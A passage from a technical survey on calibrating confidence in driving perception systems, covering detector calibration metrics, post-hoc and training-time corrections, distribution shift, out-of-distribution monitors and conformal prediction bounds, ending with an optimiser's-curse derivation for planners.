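If the same images also contained 100 pedestrians whom the detector never reported, D-ECE would stay at 0.07. The Brier score and the log-likelihood would not change either, because all three measures average over reported boxes and a missed pedestrian has no box. The detector would have found 740 of 840 objects, so its recall, the share of real objects found, would be 88%. Küppers and colleagues considered calibrating scores against recall and concluded that this is impossible from the detector's output alone, since a missed object has no confidence score to correct.

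Even very good detectors leave many objects without a confidence score. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Co-DETR, among the most accurate public detectors at the time, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. After correction, it had the lowest calibration error of the 14 detectors they compared. At its operating threshold, about 90% of its boxes were correct, but it found only 77% of the objects.

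A calibration figure therefore needs to be paired with an accuracy measure that counts missed objects. Oksuz et al. and Kuzucu et al. both use localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which adds the number of false boxes, the number of missed objects and the placement errors of correct boxes, then divides the sum by the total number of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. If every correct box in the example fits perfectly, the 100 missed pedestrians raise LRP from 0.26 to 0.33.

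Boxes with very low scores cause the opposite problem by lowering the measured calibration error. Images in COCO's validation set contain 7.3 labelled objects on average, but Oksuz and colleagues found that ATSS, a common detector, outputs 86.4 boxes per image. When they added one-pixel dummy boxes with zero confidence, LaECE fell as the number of dummy boxes grew, because these boxes matched no objects and were therefore perfectly calibrated. In the example, 1,000 such boxes would halve D-ECE to 0.035 without changing anything that a planner uses.

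An evaluator can avoid this by discarding boxes below a confidence threshold before calculating the error, but the ranking of methods can then depend on the threshold. Many papers use 0.3. When Kuzucu and colleagues varied it, Cal-DETR, then the leading method for calibrating a detector during training, ranked first only at 0.3. Temperature scaling beat it at all the other thresholds they tested.

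Calibration does not fix the miss rate either. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes this point about fire alarms and studies how to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds, without changing the detector's scores.

### Correcting the scores after training

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a trained detector's confidence scores without changing the detector. A developer runs the detector on labelled images not used in training, records each box's score and whether the box was correct, and fits a function that maps the old score to a new one. On the road, the software applies that function to every score. The methods differ mainly in which functions they allow.

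Temperature scaling divides the logit *z* by a single number *T*, so the new score is sigmoid(*z*/*T*). The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on the held-out boxes. A *T* above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5. For the 1,000 boxes, the best value is about 1.39, which changes 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.60 to 0.57. D-ECE falls only to 0.033, because the score of 0.60 should be 0.50, and temperature scaling cannot bring a score above 0.5 down to 0.5.

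Platt scaling adds a shift, so the new score is sigmoid(*az* + *b*). With *a* ≈ 0.87 and *b* ≈ −0.35, it changes 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.50 exactly. It would also lower 0.80 to 0.70, but the example contains no boxes at 0.80, so the correct value there is unknown. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, the shift lowered Kuzucu and colleagues' LaECE₀ from 12.7 points to 9.6.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher old score should never produce a lower new one. The developer sorts the boxes by score and looks for places where the share of correct boxes falls as the score rises. Suppose equal numbers of boxes at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are correct 40%, 55%, 50% and 70% of the time. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 52.5%. It repeats this until no such pair is left. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve, but fitting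 it takes more data than fitting two parameters, and boxes on the same step all get the same score.

Kuzucu and colleagues adapted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to detectors. They first discarded low-scoring boxes, which would otherwise dominate the fit, and then fit a separate function for each class. They then chose a second threshold for the corrected scores. For LaECE₀, the target for each box was its IoU instead of a 0 or 1.

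Correcting a module's confidence can also change its decisions. For example, using a separate correction function for each class can reverse the confidence ranking of a car box and a pedestrian box. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) similarly warns that, in networks that assign a class to every pixel, a correction fitted on a small set of images can make the resulting map worse. It recommends corrections that cannot change which class scores highest.

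Developers can correct the uncertainty in box positions in the same way, by scaling the predicted variances. In the camera detector that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested, fitting a separate correction for each class reduced the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of position intervals from 4.4 points to 1.7. But a formula that ignored the network's variances and used only the object's class and distance had a gap of just 2.4 points. Coverage can evidently be nearly right even when the intervals contain little information about which boxes are badly placed.

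### Correcting the scores during training

The alternative is to add a calibration penalty to the training loss:

total loss = detection loss + λ × calibration penalty

For each batch of training images, the network predicts boxes, the software matches them to labels, and a calibration penalty grows with the mismatch between confidence and correctness. The usual weight updates then reduce the detection loss and this penalty together, with λ setting the penalty's weight. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) builds its penalty from the counts of true and false detections. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) covers class confidence and box position jointly.

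If a detector gives two boxes of the same class the same score, rescaling based on the score alone must give them the same new score, whereas training can teach the network to score them differently. But each attempt requires a full retraining, and the penalty, like the rest of the training loss, is computed on training data, where the detector may make few of the mistakes it will make on new streets. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches for classifiers by making the post-hoc fit part of training, without a held-out set.

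### Which approach works better?

Oksuz and colleagues trained four detectors on COCO and tested them on 45,000 images from a different collection. For each class, they fitted a straight line to predict a box's IoU from its original score, counting false boxes as zero. Calibration error (LaECE) fell from 43.3 points to 17.7 for Faster R-CNN and from 32.0 to 17.4 for RS R-CNN. It barely changed for Deformable DETR, from 15.9 to 15.7, and rose slightly for ATSS, from 15.7 to 16.8. In a driving version of the test, it fell from 26.5 to 9.8 for Faster R-CNN and from 16.8 to 9.0 for ATSS. Detection accuracy, measured by LRP, did not change in any of the six cases.

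That study didn't compare post-hoc correction with special training losses. Papers proposing such losses had done so and generally found that the losses worked better. Kuzucu and colleagues traced much of this advantage to how those papers had fitted the post-hoc method. For detectors trained on COCO, the papers had fitted temperature scaling on images from another collection, Objects365. Kuzucu and colleagues deliberately repeated this mistake with isotonic regression and got a D-ECE of 14.2 points, worse than the uncorrected detector's 12.8. When they fitted isotonic regression on COCO images, the D-ECE was 1.3.

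The table shows their main comparison, with Deformable DETR on COCO and all errors in percentage points.

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| TCD (training loss) | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| BPC (training loss) | 9.8 | 13.1 |
| Cal-DETR (training method) | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
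| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Post-hoc correction performs best by a wide margin on whichever measure the developer fits it to, but it can make the other measure worse than no correction would, as the LaECE of 16.3 shows. A developer therefore needs to decide what the confidence score should mean before fitting the correction.

Part of the apparent benefit of special training for calibration came from weak baselines. Earlier papers had trained detectors on Cityscapes with a schedule made for COCO, which is about 40 times larger. With larger images and four times as much training, the calibration error (D-ECE) of ordinary Deformable DETR fell from 13.8 to 2.9, below the 4.0 that Cal-DETR reached under the same schedule.

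Isotonic regression also reduced LaECE₀ on all 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tried, from 10.6–34.4 points to 6.7–8.9. It improved the scores of individual boxes much less. On Cityscapes, LaECE₀ fell from 20.3 to 9.0, but the average difference between a box's score and its own IoU fell only from 26.0 to 23.7.

The comparison favours post-hoc methods in one respect. Kuzucu and colleagues split the validation images at random, fitted the correction on one half and tested it on the other, so the labelled examples used for fitting came from the same distribution as the test images. A developer can get the same advantage by labelling images from the streets where a vehicle will drive, but the advantage shrinks when conditions change.

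Later research on 3D detectors has supported this result and qualified it. Beemelmanns and colleagues adapted two training methods, Cal-DETR and TCD, to their camera and LiDAR detectors and found little or no benefit. A single isotonic function for all ten object classes lowered the LiDAR detector's D-ECE from 15.5 points to 9.9, and a separate function for each class lowered it to 1.9. The researchers caution that both training methods were designed for 2D images. TCD, for instance, depends on IoU, and in 3D a small object's predicted box can easily miss the true box entirely, so the loss provides little training signal. A training loss designed for 3D might therefore still help.

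In 2025, Schröder and colleagues introduced two training penalties for calibration, one for the top class only and one for the probabilities of all classes. Their best combination for CenterPoint and PillarNet was the penalty for all classes followed by isotonic regression. So a training loss can improve on post-hoc correction alone, at least when the scores of the lower-ranked classes matter.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts the finding of Kuzucu and colleagues and argues that special training is now worthwhile only for properties that rescaling can't recover. Its example is the definition of a correct box for tiny people in infrared images from drones. If a box 40 pixels square is two pixels off to one side, its IoU is 0.90. The same error with a box four pixels square gives an IoU of 0.33, so a good detection counts as false. The paper replaces IoU with a measure of distance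 that doesn't depend on size. A developer could also fit isotonic regression to this better definition without retraining. Retraining is necessary only if the old definition has made the network rank its boxes badly, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking within a class.

### Bins and small samples

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.82 are correct 92% of the time, and 100 with a confidence of 0.88 are correct 78% of the time. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the precision are both 85%, so the measured error is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises it to 10 points. Papers also use different numbers of bins. Kuzucu and colleagues used 10 for D-ECE, while Beemelmanns and colleagues used 25 and averaged the result over 12 confidence thresholds. A D-ECE of 1.3 in one paper therefore isn't necessarily better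 than 1.9 in the other.

Kuzucu and colleagues avoid averaging by comparing each box's score with its own IoU. This is reasonable for IoU, which can take any value from 0 to 1, but it fails when the only outcomes are correct and false. If 90% of boxes are correct, a calibrated score of 0.9 differs from the outcome by 0.18 on average, while an overconfident score of 1 differs by only 0.10. The Brier score is a better check for such outcomes and needs no bins.

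A second problem is that small bins inflate ECE. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so random variation raises it on average. If a perfectly calibrated detector puts ten boxes in a bin at 0.9, the expected gap is 7 percentage points, as large as the error of the overconfident detector in the worked example. With 1,000 boxes, it is 0.8 points. An evaluator can estimate this effect by simulating outcomes from the reported scores and calculating the resulting ECE. The Brier score has no such bias, although it still varies from sample to sample, and neither measure makes up for a lack of data on very rare failures.

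### Groups hidden in the average

Suppose 60 of the 600 boxes scored at 0.95 come from night scenes, and only 30 of those are correct. Then 510 of the other 540 boxes, or 94.4%, are correct. Lowering every 0.95 to 0.90 makes the average score match the overall accuracy, but still overstates the night boxes, only half of which are correct. The daytime scores, which were almost exactly right, are now too low. D-ECE is zero after this change, but rises to 0.048 if the evaluator bins day and night separately.

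Küppers and colleagues found that calibration can also vary within an image. The R-FCN detector was much worse calibrated near the edges of COCO photographs than in the middle. In driving, a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears near the edge of the image. They also give the example of an artificial detector with an ordinary ECE of 7.3%. A correction based on confidence alone lowers this to 1.1%, but the error is still 8.7% when measured with separate bins for different parts of the image. A correction that also uses the box's position lowers the error by location to 3.3% but leaves the ordinary ECE at 2.2%, so anyone comparing only the ordinary ECE would choose the worse correction.

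Their method extends Platt scaling by giving the logistic function the box's position and size along with the score. *Calib3D* similarly varies its correction with depth in 3D scenes. Such corrections help only with differences that the developer has thought of and the vehicle can measure at run time. A separate correction for night would lower the Brier score in the example from 0.154 to 0.143, but only if the vehicle can detect that it is night.

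Each division also leaves less data in every group. Ten bins each for confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height produce 100,000 combinations. Even the simple night correction uses only 60 boxes, so the true precision behind the observed 50% could plausibly be between 37% and 63%. Rare classes also have little data. On LVIS, a dataset with around 1,000 classes, isotonic regression lowered the LaECE₀ of the detector Mask R-CNN only from 25.2 to 17.1 points, which is still roughly twice what remained after correction on COCO.

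### Mistakes in the labels

All of these calculations assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose 45 of the 60 false boxes at 0.95 are real objects that the annotators overlooked. The detector is then correct 97.5% of the time, so 0.95 is slightly too low and lowering it to 0.90 makes the calibration worse. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) studies such labeling errors in common benchmarks. It reports that isotonic regression greatly reduced calibration error for every model and dataset tested, but the regression was fitted to the original annotations, so the result shows agreement with labels that include these errors.

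An object that both the annotators and the detector overlook is harder to discover. If both miss a cyclist in dark clothes, the cyclist counts as neither a false box nor a miss, so even recall looks better than it is. Annotators who start from a similar detector's boxes will probably overlook more of the same objects. They can do better than the detector if they have information it lacked, such as LiDAR data for a camera detector, or later frames in which the cyclist is closer.

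Developers can also ask several people to label the same images. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses such labels to calibrate an ensemble of detectors. If a model reports no box where others do, the method counts its confidence there as zero. For example, if two of five models report an object at 0.9 and the other three miss it, the combined score is 0.36 instead of 0.9. An object that all five miss still gets no score.

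## Does calibrated confidence hold when conditions change?

Calibration usually gets worse when the conditions of use differ from those of training or calibration, which researchers call distribution shift. A developer fits a correction to confidence scores using images from particular streets, seasons and times of day. The correction depends only on the score, not the weather. If it lowers 0.95 to 0.90, it does the same in fog, even if only 70% of the detections with that score are correct in fog.

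### Distorted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large-scale test of confidence under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also trained a model to predict clicks on online adverts and replaced a growing share of its input categories with random ones.

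They compared uncorrected softmax scores with temperature scaling, dropout sampling, ensembles of ten networks, and several Bayesian methods, which learn a range of values for a network's weights. They always set the temperature using undistorted data. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) in percentage points across the distorted versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the versions met or exceeded.

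| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advert clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted photographs, but its error rose as the distortion increased. It was still better than no correction on both photograph collections, though worse on the advert data.

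Ensembles stayed best calibrated on strongly distorted photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks that agree on a clean photograph tend to disagree on a badly blurred one, so their average confidence falls along with their accuracy. This result doesn't carry over directly to driving, because Beemelmanns and colleagues found that merging the boxes of several detectors introduced new errors.

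Every method did worse on inputs from classes it was not trained on. In one test, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria were tested on sequences from those ten and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Fog, snow, night and another city

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their camera and LiDAR detectors. They added ten kinds of artificial corruption, including snow, fog, motion blur and missing laser beams, to the nuScenes city drives at three strengths. They had trained the detectors and fitted the confidence corrections on the uncorrupted drives. The table shows the calibration error (D-ECE) in percentage points.

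| Scores | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, ordinary | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression, one function for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, one function per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Under corruption, the corrections lost much of their accuracy but were still of some use. The separate functions for each class removed over 40% of the camera detector's error and two thirds of the LiDAR detector's. The paper describes the corrected scores as close to the uncorrected ones, which is true of the single function on the camera detector but not of the separate functions.

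The method in the last row of the table uses the feature density described earlier, which is low for objects unlike those in the training data. With temperature scaling, for example, it multiplies the temperature by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that depends on the density. If the ordinary temperature is 1.39, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.89 for a typical object and can't fall below 0.85 for even the most unusual one. Beemelmanns and colleagues capped the factor so that outliers would not cause very large corrections.

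Adding the density to the per-class isotonic regression reduced the average error only slightly, and the effect varied by type of corruption. For the LiDAR detector, the error fell from 8.6 points to 6.8 when laser beams were missing, but rose from 7.4 to 9.0 in snow and from 6.4 to 7.0 in fog. The developers had tuned the adjustment on ordinary drives, so they could not learn from the tuning data how much to lower a score in snow.

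They also trained and calibrated a camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Its calibration error was 10.1 points without correction, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with density added. The position intervals transferred poorly. Correction reduced the average gap between their stated and actual coverage only from 10.1 points to 8.6, which is five times the gap the same correction left in the ordinary test.

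These corruptions are simulated. In an unreviewed manuscript, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used real images instead. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another collection, ACDC, so the streets and cameras may have changed along with the weather.

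The calibration error of DETR, a transformer detector, rose from 43.8 points on clear days to 57.9 at night. For Faster R-CNN, it rose from 20.2 to 25.6 at night and 28.4 in rain. The three YOLO detectors, a fast type common in robotics, had a calibration error of about 1.4 points at night, slightly lower than by day, although their detection accuracy (mAP50) fell by 53% to 58%.

A detector can have a low calibration error at night and still miss most people. The best of the YOLO detectors found 55% of labelled people on clear days and 36% at night, but its calibration error fell from 2.1 points to 1.4 because the measure leaves out people the detector did not draw a box around. Boxes with scores near zero may also have lowered the error.

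### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle could also try to recognise inputs for which its scores may no longer be valid. A detector of unfamiliar inputs calculates a single number for each input and raises an alarm if the number is on the wrong side of a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examine two popular choices for that number. One is the highest softmax score, where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the network's internal features for the input, *e*, with the average features μ of each class *c* in the training data:

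squared distance = the smallest value over all classes *c* of (*e* − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (*e* − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ describes how much the features vary within a class, so the formula measures distance in standard deviations. If a single feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for cars, an object with a value of 16 is three standard deviations from the mean and has a squared distance of 9.

To set the threshold, a developer can calculate the distance for held-out familiar images and choose the value that 95% of them stay below. The detector then raises a false alarm on about 5% of familiar frames, or once every two seconds on average at ten frames per second. A looser threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. The developer doesn't know how many, because they have no representative sample of inputs that nobody anticipated.

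Some unfamiliar inputs can't be detected at any sensible threshold. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which should be larger for less familiar inputs, was larger for a random dog than for a random image of a known class only 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had never needed the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned them.

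Larger networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes also had this problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's features, using labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still could not completely separate the harder sets. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse for others, so a developer would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

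Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors, because a perception module can also misread familiar ones. Suppose a vehicle processes 1,000 frames, 100 of them unfamiliar, and its perception module misreads 20 of the unfamiliar frames and 30 of the 900 familiar ones. The detector raises 100 alarms but misses 30 of the 50 errors. Eighty of the alarms are unnecessary because the module reads those frames correctly. For example, a frame may show a car in an unusual colour that the module still locates correctly.

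Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong outputs. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected novelty did not identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion and points out that classifiers often misclassify some of their own training examples.

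*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) discusses monitors for a system that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. It distinguishes monitors that detect images unlike the training data from those that predict the model's own errors, and adds a check that the aircraft is operating in the conditions the system was designed for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a reason to monitor the model itself, which is that an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the internal features that output normally depends on are missing. The paper proposes discarding the output in such cases.

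### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives an error bound with a guaranteed coverage, the share of cases in which the bound holds, and it doesn't rely on the module's own confidence being right. Suppose a developer wants a circle around each forecast position that contains the pedestrian's true position at least 90% of the time. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

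1. Collect 99 cases that the forecaster did not train on, and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position in each.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the bound. In general, with *n* cases and an error target α, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. Draw a circle with this radius around every new forecast.

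The argument for the guarantee is a matter of counting. If the new case is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it takes one of the last ten places, so

*P*(new error ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − α = 0.9

The forecaster can be badly calibrated, and its errors need not follow a bell curve. A poor forecaster simply gets a large circle.

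The 90% probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of a particular bound typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 9,999 cases by about 0.3. Lower target error rates also require more data, since a finite bound needs at least nine calibration cases for a 10% error rate and 999,999 for a rate of one in a million.

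Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, apply the method to runway boxes. A later stage of the landing system crops the image to the box and looks for the runway's corners, so the box has to contain the whole runway. They calculate a separate margin for each side of the box and divide the error target by four, because an error on any side can cut off part of the runway. With 99 cases and a total target of 10%, each side gets 2.5%, so its margin is the 98th smallest error. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's width or height.

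A margin around a box can't help if there is no box. A method called conformal risk control can count missed objects too, by calibrating the confidence threshold above which the vehicle keeps a box. For each threshold τ, the developer calculates *R*(τ), the average fraction of labelled objects missed per image, and chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(τ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

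With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average across those images must not exceed 19.2%. Some budgets are unattainable if there are objects the detector doesn't box at any threshold.

### What the average leaves out

The 90% coverage applies to all cases together, not to each kind of scene. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration cases come from daytime and 100 from night. A bound that contains 93% of the daytime errors and only 63% of the night errors still reaches the required 90% overall.

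*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested conformal methods on small photographs, 10% of which came from a corrupted collection. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall, but the standard one fell short on the images where the classifier was least reliable.

Vladimir Vovk proved in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (2012) that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Camera images practically never repeat, so the calibration data contain no measured error for the exact image in front of the vehicle. The error on that image could be enormous without changing the calibration data. A bound that guarantees 90% coverage however large that error is must be infinite at least 90% of the time. A method could meet this guarantee by answering "anywhere at all"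 nine times out of ten and giving an empty region the tenth time, but a planner can't use either answer.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that relaxing the requirement helps little. If the 90% must hold in every possible group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the bounds have to be about as wide as ordinary bounds with 99.9% coverage, because all of the permitted errors could otherwise fall in one group. A guarantee is much easier to give for a few groups that the developer names in advance, since each has its own calibration data.

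### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Weather violates this assumption because, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, it persists for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so a foggy drive is not a random draw from a mixed collection. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that changes in weather, lighting or sensors may invalidate its driving detector's guarantee.

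Taylor and colleagues measured the effect using conformal risk control with a 20% budget for missed objects. On DAWN, a set of about 1,000 traffic images in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. It exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits of the data, so one unlucky split can't explain the result. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

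In theory, the expected miss fraction rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is 0.3, a 20% budget still guarantees an expected miss fraction of at most 50%. But if someone can always tell foggy images from clear ones, the event "the image is foggy" has probability 1 in fog and 0 in clear weather. The distance is then 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the miss fraction.

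Shift can also make a bound too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated trajectory forecasts to a 90% coverage target on traffic slower than 5 m/s. Coverage was 89.7% in slow traffic and 99.8% in faster traffic, where vehicles tend to follow straighter paths. The paper concludes that coverage holds when speed changes, but it tested only the change from slow to faster traffic. Bounds calibrated on fast traffic could well be too narrow for slow traffic, where vehicles turn more often.

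The same paper states that the guarantee requires exchangeability but not identical distributions. But exchangeable cases always have the same distribution, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the speed test. In another test, the forecaster was trained on four pedestrian scenes and run on a fifth, with half of the fifth scene's data used for calibration. Coverage averaged 90.9%. This shows that local calibration can restore coverage in a place where the forecaster has never trained, but it doesn't show that an old calibration transfers to a new place.

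### Reweighting

If the developer knows how the mix of conditions will change, they can weight the calibration cases to match the new mix. In the example with 900 daytime and 100 night cases, suppose the vehicle moves to a route where half the driving is at night. Coverage falls to 78%, the average of 93% in daytime and 63% at night. Weighted conformal prediction gives each night case nine times the weight of a daytime case, so that night cases make up half of the total weight. It then widens the bound until the cases with errors inside it hold 90% of the weight.

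This weighting restores 90% coverage on the new route if the weights are right and errors at night are still like those in the calibration data. The 90% is an average over the route, so coverage at night can be lower. For example, the wider bound could contain 98% of daytime errors and 82% of night errors. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. It cannot correct for snow if the calibration data contain none.

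*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* names this method as a promising next step for driving. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, which is hard for camera images. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to adjust the calibration. Developers can detect an increase in fog from unlabelled images, but they can't measure how much larger the errors in fog have become.

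Another version gives less weight to calibration cases that seem remote from the current one. Taylor and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with abrupt changes, where this weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. Its guarantee includes a penalty for the remaining difference in conditions, but the size of the penalty is unknown in practice, so the choice of weights is a judgement.

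### Thresholds that adapt online

A vehicle can instead adjust the bound as it finds out how its earlier forecasts turned out. A simple rule is

new bound = old bound + η × (*m* − α)

where *m* is 1 if the true position fell outside the bound and 0 if it fell inside, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 10 cm and a 10% target, each miss widens the bound by 9 cm and each success narrows it by 1 cm. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a related rule that adjusts the error target instead of the bound.

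The rule doesn't require information about the shift or assume exchangeability. If errors never exceed 5 m, the bound stays within a range 5.1 m wide, and the number of misses differs from 10% of the forecasts by at most 51. After 10,000 forecasts, or about 17 minutes at ten per second, the miss rate is within about half a percentage point of 10%. After 100 forecasts, the same calculation guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 61%.

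A long-run average can hide a few dangerous seconds. Suppose the bound is 1 m when a car enters a dark street, and every error jumps to 3 m. If the forecasts look three seconds ahead, the first misses can't be detected until three seconds later. The bound then needs 23 misses to grow by 2 m, which takes another 2.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 74 m before the bound is large enough. A larger η would shorten the delay but make the bound fluctuate more in normal driving.

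The rule also depends on learning the truth soon after each output. A forecaster can check its prediction against the position the tracker later measures, provided the tracker is right. A detector cannot check for pedestrians it overlooked because, as Taylor and colleagues note, nothing at run time indicates a miss.

### Separate calibration for each condition

When the conditions are known in advance, a developer can calibrate a bound or threshold for each. Taylor and colleagues did this for fog, rain, snow and sand on DAWN. The miss rate in fog had been 25.1%, above the 20% budget. With separate thresholds, the rates in all four conditions were between 18.8% and 19.4%. Separate thresholds also brought the miss rate at night back within budget on BDD100K.

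The separate thresholds also produced many false alarms, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image on DAWN and 43 to 117 on BDD100K at night. The nighttime number was so high because the detector gave many real objects very low scores, and a threshold low enough to include them also admitted a lot of clutter. A planner that braked for every false box at night could hardly drive. The guarantee limits missed objects but not false alarms, so a developer has to report both.

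Taylor and colleagues propose letting the developer choose the balance between misses and false alarms. If avoiding one miss is worth λ false alarms, the vehicle should keep a box whenever its calibrated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps every box with a probability of 10% or more. This rule lets the developer decide how many false alarms a miss is worth, but it no longer guarantees a miss rate. They plan to restore that guarantee by calibrating λ itself. The rule also depends on probabilities that stay correct in bad weather.

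Calibrating separately for each condition requires enough labelled data for every one, and the guarantee depends on exchangeability within each condition. Grouping light mist with dense fog can reproduce the original problem on a smaller scale. The vehicle must also identify the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog.

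If the vehicle can't tell which condition it is in, it can always use the most cautious bound of any group. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on mixtures of 26 image domains. Standard conformal prediction missed its target for some mixtures. The most cautious bound met the target for all of them but overshot it severely, so its answers were less precise than necessary. Even this bound covers only mixtures of the groups in the calibration data, so the vehicle has no guarantee in snow if none of those groups includes it.

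## Can a planner's confidence in its own plan be trusted?

A planner scores many possible plans and carries out the one with the best score. This tends to make the winning score too optimistic, even if the planner's estimates are unbiased for each plan. The vehicle's or robot's actions may also change what people nearby do, so the forecasts behind the plan may no longer hold.

### Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated risk

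Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each with a true 5% risk of ending in an emergency stop. Its estimates are unbiased (right on average), but each has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which averages about 3.5%, even though the true risk is still 5%.

To derive the size of this gap, write each error as *s* × *Z*, where the ten values of *Z* are independent and follow a standard bell curve. The lowest *Z* is above a value *x* only if all ten are, so

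*P*(lowest *Z* > *x*) = (1 − Φ(*x*))¹⁰

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single *Z* is at most *x*. The average of the lowest *Z* is then

∫ *x* × 10 φ(*x*) (1 − Φ(*x*))⁹ d*x* ≈ −1.54

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. The lowest estimate is therefore about 1.54 *s* below the truth on average. It is too high only if all ten errors are positive, which happens once in 1,024 cases.

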